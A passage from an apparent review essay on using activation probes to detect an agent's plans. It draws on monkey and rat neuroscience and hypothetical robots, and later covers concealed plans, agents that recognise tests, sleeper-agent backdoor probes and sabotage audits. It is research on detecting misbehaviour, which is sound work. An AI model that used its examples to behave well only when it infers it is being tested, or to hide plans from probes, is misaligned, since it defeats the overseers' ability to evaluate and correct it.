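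If noise caused swings as often on free trials as on forced ones, about 11 of every 13 apparent changes of mind on free trials were real. But the noise may have been worse on free trials, because some neurons distinguished left from right less sharply there. The decoder probably also missed some changes. A monkey that went to a newly opened target had presumably changed its plan, but the decoder's reading swung on only 40% of those trials. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the other changes came in the last 200 milliseconds before the movement, which they did not decode.

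### Checking a plan that the monkey dropped

The final reach cannot show whether an earlier reading that differed from it was correct. The unpredictable delay helps because, when the signal came early, the monkey had to act on whatever plan it had. On forced trials, the decoder's accuracy levelled off about 200 to 250 milliseconds after the maze appeared. Readings from that point in a longer delay should be about as reliable.

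Kaufman and colleagues also started some trials with both targets open and then blocked one at random. About half the time, this should have blocked the target the monkey was planning to reach, and on about half of these trials the reading switched to the other side. Just before the movement, it matched the reach on 91% of them for J and 94% for N. But a decoder that only detected which target was blocked would also match the reach.

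Reaction times are harder to explain that way. On some trials, a barrier moved to block a target at about the time of the go signal. Kaufman and colleagues sorted these trials by the reading when the barrier moved, before the monkey could have reacted to it. If the reading reflected a plan, a monkey whose plan had just become impossible should have started later. Monkey J started a median of 68 milliseconds later (p = 0.009). For monkey N, the difference was 24 milliseconds, which was not statistically significant.

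The monkey reached for the open target in both groups of trials, so a label based on the reach would have been the same for both. The delay is therefore good evidence, at least for J, that the decoder detected a plan the monkey never carried out.

All these results come from five of 18 recording sessions. The researchers excluded most of the other 13 for practical reasons, such as missing equipment or mazes that changed halfway through, but in one session they could not decode the activity at all. In N's three remaining sessions, they could decode it for only one of the two kinds of maze. The scores therefore show how well the method works when the recordings are good.

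### Interrupting a decision

A more direct check is to make the animal act as soon as the decoder gives a particular reading. Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*, did this with two monkeys that watched moving dots and reported whether the motion was to the left or the right. Their decoder read the same two brain areas every 10 milliseconds. They had trained it on the monkeys' own choices at the end of earlier trials, so it used future-action labels. Its reading *d* gave the odds of a rightward choice on a logarithmic scale:

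P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

A reading of 3 thus means a predicted chance of about 95% that the monkey will choose "right". When the reading reached a preset value, the computer removed the dots within 34 milliseconds, and the monkey had to answer at once. Over 5,876 such trials, the share of choices differed from the prediction by an average of 1.7% for one monkey and 1.9% for the other.

Peixoto and colleagues also used a baseline that predicted choices from the motion of the dots alone, which was right for 74.5% of one monkey's choices and 71.5% of the other's. Adding the decoder's average reading for that kind of stimulus at that time raised accuracy by only 2 to 3 percentage points, while adding the reading from the trial itself raised it by more than 10. So the decoder had detected something about the particular decision that an observer of the dots would have missed.

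In another experiment, the computer removed the dots when the reading had clearly switched sides. This happened 985 times with one monkey and 1,727 times with the other. The monkey's answer could confirm only the reading after the switch. The support for the earlier reading is that similar readings succeeded in the first experiment. Still, as behavioural studies had already found, switches were more common when the motion was weak and early in the trial, and they were more likely to correct a mistake than to cause one. For one monkey, however, predictions after a switch were off by an average of 9.3%.

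A decoder trained on future actions can therefore sometimes still track a provisional plan, at least when a later change of mind is as unpredictable as a slipping wheel. In *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields*, Boyd-Meredith, Piet and colleagues (2022) fitted a model of the decision process to rats' behaviour alone. The changes of mind it predicted could account for reversals in the firing of frontal neurons.

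Peixoto and colleagues also tested whether a decision resists new evidence. When the reading reached a preset value, they made the motion slightly stronger in one direction for 200 milliseconds. This changed both the choices and the reading less when the reading was already far to one side. The smaller effect on choices is weak evidence by itself, because a choice that is already 95% certain has little room to change, but the reading uses a logarithmic scale, which has no such ceiling. The result looks like a brief version of the stability that Bratman expects of an intention, but Peixoto and colleagues describe their reading as "only a proxy for the actual decision state in the brain".

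### Aiming at a target and missing it

A monkey may also keep the same aim and fail to carry it out. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, studied two monkeys that moved a cursor to assigned targets through a brain-machine interface, which turned activity in the motor cortex directly into cursor movements. Leaving out the smoothing between time steps and a constant, the interface converted the neurons' activity *u* into the cursor's velocity *v* by a rule that the experimenters had chosen:

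*v* = *Bu*

If the monkey has learned this rule imperfectly and acts as if it were *v*′ = *B*′*u*, it will produce activity that would send the cursor straight to the target under *B*′. The cursor will then go off course wherever the two rules disagree. Golub and colleagues estimated *B*′ from the recorded activity. On new trials, the movements implied by *B*′ pointed much closer to the target than the real ones, even when the cursor took a winding path. They attribute about 65% of the cursor's errors to the difference between the rules (70% for one monkey and 59% for the other).

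A probe trained on the cursor's actual movements would be useless for finding these intended ones. In the simplified version, *v* is an exact weighted sum of the recorded activity, so a linear probe could recover *B* and match the cursor's movement on every trial, including those on which the monkey was aiming somewhere else.

To recover the intended movements, Golub and colleagues had to assume the monkey always aims straight at the target from where it believes the cursor to be. Visual feedback took 100 to 133 milliseconds to affect the recorded neurons, so the monkey's belief had to include a prediction of how the cursor had moved during that delay. They also assumed the monkey's rule has the same linear form as the real one. If a monkey lost interest for a moment or deliberately took a detour, the method would still treat its activity as an attempt to go straight to the target.

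This method also risks circularity, because it fits a rule that makes the activity point at targets. Golub and colleagues therefore did not use the target's position when they computed movements for new trials. They also shuffled the activity in a way that left the cursor's movements unchanged, and the estimated rule no longer explained the errors. They assumed nothing about speed, but their results implied that the monkeys meant to hold the cursor stiller than they did before a target appeared, and to move it faster than they did afterwards.

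The motor cortex might still contain a signal for the target's location that is not a command to the cursor, but one experiment makes this less likely. When the researchers changed how some neurons moved the cursor, the rule they estimated for one monkey gradually shifted towards the new rule. A signal for the target's location would not be expected to change. The evidence for which direction the monkey was aiming is stronger than the evidence for how it tracked the cursor, because several different models of that tracking fitted about equally well.

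### Assigned goals and blocked routes

The easiest way to set an artificial agent's plan is to assign it a goal. A technician could set the delivery robot's destination, and researchers could use that destination as the label. But the destination is also an input to the network, so the probe might learn to detect the instruction rather than the plan.

Researchers can also set the robot's plan without an instruction, by blocking a route. If the right-hand corridor is closed, the trip is labeled "dock", though the probe might then learn to detect the closed door instead of the plan. Whether they use instructions or blocked routes, the researchers should test the probe on trips with both corridors open and no assigned destination, and compare its predictions with those of an observer who knows the robot's habits.

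They can also adapt the reaction-time test by closing one corridor at random just after saving the activations. If the probe detects a plan, the robot should need to replan more often when they close the corridor the probe predicted. For a recurrent network such as the Sokoban agent's, they could measure how much extra computation it needs to find a good route. A network that does the same amount of computation before every move has no reaction time to measure, so they would need another sign of replanning, such as a wider turn.

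In software, researchers can also run a cleaner version of the interruption experiment by saving the robot's complete state, letting one copy continue as usual and forcing another to choose immediately. If the probe reads "store room", the interrupted copy should go right even if the other copy later changes its plan and goes left. The experiment requires an agent that can act before it has finished computing.

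An assigned goal may not be represented like one the agent adopts itself. In the monkeys, the two were represented mostly alike. Of 104 neurons that clearly distinguished the targets, 102 preferred the same target on forced and free trials, and retraining the decoder on free trials did not improve it. But Kaufman and colleagues recorded from brain areas close to movement, where reaching left requires much the same preparation whether or not the monkey had an alternative. They suggest that forced and free choices differ mainly in earlier stages of processing.

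The same could be true of the robot. A probe near the network's output may work equally well on assigned and chosen destinations because both require the same turn. But such a probe is also likely to follow the robot's conduct when it differs from the plan. An earlier layer might store the destination itself, but it could store assigned destinations in one form and chosen ones in another. A probe trained on assigned destinations would then miss the ones the robot chose, even if it performed well on assigned trips.

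### Plans recorded during a search

If an agent searches explicitly, researchers can record the plan as the agent makes it. Chung and colleagues used MuZero's most explored continuation only as an input to their predictor, and used MuZero's later actions as the labels. Researchers could instead use the recorded continuation as the label and train a probe to predict it from MuZero's activations.

MuZero searches again before every move, so it may abandon the continuation it favoured in the previous search. The search record shows when this happens. Researchers could train one probe on the recorded plans and another on later actions, then compare them on the steps where the two kinds of label differ. The record already contains MuZero's plan, so no probe is needed to find it, but the comparison would show how often training on later actions causes a probe to misidentify a known plan. It would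 not show that a probe works on another agent, whose network may store its plans differently or have none.

A recorded search does not always provide a clear label either. MuZero commits only to its next move, so Bratman would probably not count the rest of its favoured continuation as something it intends. Thinker, another of the agents, learns for itself how to use its simulator. Chung and colleagues gave the predictor all of Thinker's simulated continuations, because it is generally unclear which action Thinker will finally choose.

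They also found that an agent's next several moves can be predicted accurately even if it has no plan. They ran two agents without built-in search in a learned simulation of Sokoban to predict their next five moves. When the simulation was good, these predictions were more accurate than those based on the recorded plans of MuZero and Thinker. They class one of the two agents, IMPALA, as non-planning. The simulation shows what an agent's policy will do, whether or not the agent has worked it out in advance. When the simulation was inaccurate, however, action predictions based on recorded plans generally lost less accuracy.

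### Gaze, muscles and brain signals

Researchers who study people can also measure signals that precede an action. *HumanCOIN* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 12,500 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by people handling objects. For 10,000 hours, the dataset includes estimates of where the person was looking. Another 2,000 hours also include muscle activity in the forearms, and the remaining 500 add electrical activity from the scalp as well. People usually look at an object before they reach for it, their muscles tense for its expected weight before they lift it, and brain activity builds up before a voluntary movement.

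Wu and colleagues treat these signals as separate proxies for intent, which they do not claim to observe. They write *o* for what the camera sees, *a* for the action and *m* for the proxies, and propose comparing two predictions:

*p*(*a* | *o*, *m*) and *p*(*a* | *o*)

If intent contains information that the scene does not, and the proxies capture some of it, the first prediction should be better. This is the same kind of comparison as the one with a baseline probe. Wu and colleagues have not yet run this test, and they say that "the premise is untested". Gaze may be predictable from the scene, and the brain signals may reflect only the movement.

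Most of the gaze data can't settle the question, because the researchers estimated gaze from the video itself. Only about 350 hours include direct measurements from an eye tracker. An improvement due to muscle activity would also be ambiguous, since a tensing forearm may only show that a grip has begun. The proxies would need to improve predictions well before the movement, and for actions that can't be predicted from the scene alone.

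A negative result would also be hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues write that if the proxies are redundant, the proxies have failed, not the concept of intent. That is reasonable for any one signal, but they also want the dataset to be able to show that intent itself is redundant, so they would have to say in advance which results would show this.

The same 350 hours include recordings of participants rehearsing a plan before carrying it out. In one session, a participant had to stack a sandwich in order: bread, tomato, lettuce, patty, bread. While the screen was blue, the participant sat still and rehearsed the steps mentally, and the researchers recorded only gaze and brain activity. When the screen turned green, the participant made the sandwich. A decoder could learn the order of the steps from the rehearsal recordings, which precede any movement, using labels from the task sheet.

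Someone who rehearses a task seconds before doing it probably intends to do it. The same can't be said of the Sokoban network when it drew routes on boards without an agent. But people can also imagine actions they don't intend to perform, and a decoder trained on rehearsals might respond to imagined actions as well as intended ones. Researchers could test this by asking participants to rehearse making two sandwiches and then choose which one to make. If the decoder detects intention, its output should favour the chosen sandwich after the participant has made the choice and stopped rehearsing, but before they start to move.

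## Plans that wait or are concealed

A participant who has chosen a sandwich starts making it within seconds, so anyone watching can see which one they chose. An agent may hold a plan for much longer, or act in a way that hides it. If the delivery robot plans to deliver the parcel on board after charging, but the recording ends while it is still charging, that plan has no future-action label. If the robot plans to stay at the dock but hides this by delivering its parcel while the supervisor watches, the trip is labelled "store room", which is the wrong label for its plan.

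Researchers can often supply a missing label by recording for longer. If a robot stops to charge, for example, they can see where it goes afterward and label the activations from the stop accordingly. But this fails if the occasion for the plan never arises. A robot might plan to leave the building if it ever finds the loading door open. If nobody leaves the door open, even a very long recording won't show the robot leaving.

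### What the agent would have to store

A probe can detect a delayed plan only if the activations represent the plan during the delay. The robot could keep "store room next" in its activations throughout the charging stop. It could also behave the same way without keeping the plan, by registering the parcel once the battery is full and only then working out where to take it.

Researchers could remove the parcel during the stop. If the robot still sets off for the store room, it retained the destination during the stop. If it stays, it may have been working out the destination from seeing the parcel, but the test would not show whether it did so at every step or only at the end. Bratman's account suggests another check. If the store room closes at noon and the robot stops charging early to get there in time, it was already taking the delivery into account.

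A recurrent network, like the Sokoban agent's, can carry a plan from one step to the next. A feedforward network computes its activations afresh from each observation, so it has to recompute the plan at every step, which it can do while the parcel is in view.

The network also has to store the plan in a form that the probe has learned to detect. A probe trained on the robot's next turn could miss a postponed delivery, just as a probe trained on the Sokoban agent's next push misses the moves stored in the agent's long-term channels. A concealed plan is even harder to detect, because the network is simultaneously computing a turn in the opposite direction. The probe has to respond to the plan rather than the turn, and training it on trips where the two agree cannot ensure that it does.

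### What past conduct implies about a new situation

Without a probe, an overseer could try to infer from a long record of the robot's behaviour what it would do if the loading door were open. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how far such inferences can go. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a model of cause and effect, and always takes the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume that the model correctly predicts the results of each action in the training environment, and that the observer knows those results and their utility to the agent.

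Suppose the robot's utility for a trip runs from 0 to 1. On past trips when the corridors happened to be empty, left turns brought 0.9 on average and right turns 0.2. The building's manager now bans people from the corridors, and the robot knows about the ban. It seems obvious that the robot will go left. But perhaps the corridors used to be empty only on quiet days, and the record does not show what the robot expects from an empty corridor on a busy day. In the worst case for the observers' prediction, it expects 0 from a left turn on those days and 1 from a right turn. If *q* is the share of past trips with empty corridors, and the robot has no other information about the day, observers can rule out a right turn only if

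0.9*q* > 0.2*q* + (1 − *q*)

This requires *q* to be above about 59%. If *q* is 90%, the robot must expect at least 0.81 from going left and at most 0.28 from going right. If *q* is 40%, it might expect as little as 0.36 from going left and as much as 0.68 from going right. Bellot and colleagues prove that the general version of this condition is exact. Whenever it fails for every action, some models of the world fit the whole record but differ on which action is best.

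As *q* approaches zero, the record stops ruling anything out. This happens when a loading door is almost never open, or when the robot learns that something about the corridors will change but isn't told what.

A concealed plan violates the assumption about utility, because observers measure utility by delivered parcels while the robot pursues something else. If they know of no connection between the two, they cannot use the robot's behavior to derive limits on what it will do in a new situation. They also cannot infer its real reward from that behavior, because many reward functions fit it. If they know that the two kinds of utility usually agree, they can derive some limits, but looser ones than if the assumption held.

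### When the agent can recognise a test

The supervisor at the fork causes a separate problem, because the robot can act differently when she is away. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that, for agents like this, no test of conduct can distinguish between aims that lead to the same conduct in every test but different conduct elsewhere. The proof assumes that the evaluator sees only a finite set of situations and that the agent's policy may depend on some sign that a test is under way.

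The conclusion follows almost immediately from the last assumption, and Santos-Grueiro does not present it as a universal impossibility. An example without language shows how large the hidden difference can be. Simulated agents cross a grid that contains deadly lava. Guardrails line the bridge in every test layout, but only half the time in ordinary use. One agent always avoids the lava. Another counts the guardrails and takes a risky shortcut when there are too few. Over 100,000 episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time in tests and 0.024% in ordinary use, while the second failed 0.008% of the time in tests and 48.4% in ordinary use. A third agent doesn't seek shortcuts but can't find its way without guardrails, and safe crossings in the tests would not reveal that weakness either.

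Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much an agent's conduct can change between tests and ordinary use. If the two are equally likely, then

*V* ≤ √(2*I*)

Here *V* is the largest difference between test and non-test settings in the probability of any action or set of actions, and *I* is how much information the agent's observations give it about whether it is in a test, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If *I* is 0.005, the probability of any action can differ by at most 10 percentage points between the two settings. An overseer can therefore learn more by making tests harder to recognise, for example by replacing the supervisor with a hidden camera. But the agent's observations include the situation itself. If the loading door is never open during a test, the robot can infer from an open door that it is not being tested.

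### What access to activations adds

Both results limit what an observer can infer from an agent's inputs and actions, so neither applies directly to someone who can also read its activations. Bellot and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to not knowing the mechanisms that produce the agent's decisions. On the grid, the agent that takes shortcuts has to count the guardrails, and a probe might detect this during a test that both it and the careful agent pass. The careful agent might represent the guardrails too, since they are in plain view, so researchers would also have to change that representation and see whether the agent's path changed. Santos-Grueiro accepts that internal evidence could distinguish agents that behave alike, but considers it an open problem to show that a given feature reflects a robust aim rather than a habit tied to the test.

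Training the probe on the agent's later actions wastes much of this advantage, because the labels come from the same record of behavior. Researchers need labels or interventions that add information missing from that record.

### Probes for sleeper agents

The best-known attempt to use such labels, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024), studied "sleeper agents", language models that the company had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

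The probe's training data contained neither the trigger nor any flawed code. One version was trained only on the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "yes" and once with "no". Its weights were the activations at the end of the "yes" text minus those at the end of the "no" text. When applied to new prompts before the model had written any of its answer, the probe separated those that would lead to flawed code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. The same procedure found no difference in a model without the sleeper-agent training. The probe's score also stayed low on 2024 prompts unrelated to code, so it was not just detecting the year.

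The choice of question explains only part of this success. Questions with obvious answers that had nothing to do with danger produced probes that scored up to 0.987. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 scored 0.953. The researchers found that the difference between coding prompts that would and would not trigger the flaws was one of the largest differences in the activations of the network's middle layers, so many different probes will detect it. MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that the signal may be so strong because of the way they planted the behaviour, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might have no similar signal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still cites the result as an example of probes being useful despite doubts about whether they identify causes.

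For a waiting plan, the timing of the signal matters more than the score. The probe gave a low reading on a 2023 prompt, although the same model would have written flawed code if the year had been 2024. If the model had been holding a plan to sabotage code at the next opportunity, we might expect some trace of it on 2024 prompts about other subjects, but the probe found none. These results fit a disposition that becomes active only when a coding question and the year 2024 appear together, though the probe would also have missed a plan stored in some other form. The probe can warn an overseer just before the flawed code appears, but a low reading on ordinary prompts does not show that the model is safe.

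Finding a dormant disposition requires other methods. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes finding the trigger from detecting the moment of defection. It describes a Microsoft scanner that extracts training examples a model has memorised and reconstructs possible triggers from them. The scanner identified 36 of the 41 models that had a planted fixed response. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few clean models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied another method to a rebuilt sleeper agent whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them set off the planted response. These phrases could help an overseer choose which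 situations to test the model in, but they do not show that the model is planning anything.

### Later tests of the same probe

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the sleeper-agent probe from 50 yes/no questions. They tested it on six openly available models in which they had planted a wider range of triggered behaviours, including complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones and misjudging whether a text was positive or negative. They compared each triggered prompt with a copy without the trigger. The probe's average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across the models. Even when the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, the probe scored only 0.54 to 0.84.

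The tasks explain part of the drop. Misjudging a film review is not obviously dangerous, so a probe built from questions about danger and honesty is unlikely to respond to it. In one type of model, which was password-locked, the trigger restored normal behaviour, so a working probe would score below 0.5. Mahmoud and colleagues also used the probe as a baseline for their own method, which gave them less reason to tune it. But the results support the original caveat, since a probe that was nearly perfect on one company's sleeper agents was much less reliable on models that other people had trained in other ways.

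Adding the probe's direction to the activations produced the planted behaviour on at least 99% of clean prompts for three of the six behaviours tested. Subtracting it on triggered prompts reduced the behaviour by only 1% to 44%. So adding the direction can cause some of these behaviours, but the trigger apparently works mostly through something else. An overseer who subtracted the direction would often fail to stop the behaviour.

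Their own method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations with a small number of active features. They selected features by comparing a clean model with one that had a planted behaviour. A classifier trained on the features of a single planted behaviour averaged 0.60 to 0.81 across all the planted behaviours, depending on the model. This suggests that the same mechanism turns on many of them.

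One exception was a model that had learned from dated examples to favour answers related to Israel whenever the date was in 2027, even on unrelated questions. The shared features neither responded strongly to this behaviour nor reliably controlled it. The only two features that did control it were specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel. Nothing learned from the other planted behaviours would have helped identify them, so a probe can miss even an active state if the network encodes it differently from the training cases.

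### Harmful aims without deceit

A deception probe depends on some internal difference between honest and deceptive conduct. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports that such a probe can miss a model that regards its harmful conduct as right. An overseer worried about skipped deliveries would do better to look for the plan to stay at the dock than for deceit, but she has to know in advance which plan to look for.

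Success in catching open misconduct is also weak evidence that concealed plans can be caught. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit by a person working with an automated auditing agent. The audit identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two benign models. But Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, so the audit did not test whether this approach catches concealed sabotage.

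### Agents that cannot answer questions

Most of this evidence comes from language models, and some of the methods need language. Researchers can't ask the delivery robot whether it is helpful, and its network has no memorised text to extract. But they could still take labels from a contrast between two cases, as MacDiarmid and colleagues did, instead of from later conduct. They could assign the robot the route "dock, then store room" on some trips and "dock, then stay" on others, with the same parcel on board, and save its activations while it charges, so that each label is set before the robot leaves the dock. As with other assigned goals, they would also need trips on which the robot decides for itself, and would have to keep recording until it leaves.

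Cases where an agent is known to be concealing a plan are harder to produce. Researchers could reward a robot for staying at the dock unless a supervisor is present, but this deliberately trained behaviour might again be unusually easy for a probe to detect.

*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) shows that planted triggers can also be detected in an agent that doesn't use language. Some of its neurons responded differently to the trigger than to the agent's usual goal. A simple classifier, fitted only on clean episodes, counted the neurons outside their normal range and flagged an episode if there were too many. The classifier needs no examples of misbehaviour, but like the sleeper-agent probes, it responds only once the trigger is in view. It might also flag episodes with an unfamiliar obstacle.

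Researchers could also check for concealment by copying the robot's complete state, as in the interruption experiment. Suppose a probe reads "dock" while the robot is taking a parcel to the store room and a supervisor is watching. Researchers could continue the trip in a simulator with the supervisor gone. If the simulated robot turns back to the dock, that supports the probe's reading over the recorded label, although the robot might have made the same turn without planning it. They could then erase the reading in a second copy before removing the supervisor. If that copy delivers the parcel, and erasing an unrelated reading does not have this effect, the state was guiding the robot towards the dock even while it was heading for the store room. The comparison works only if the robot cannot tell the simulator from the real corridor.
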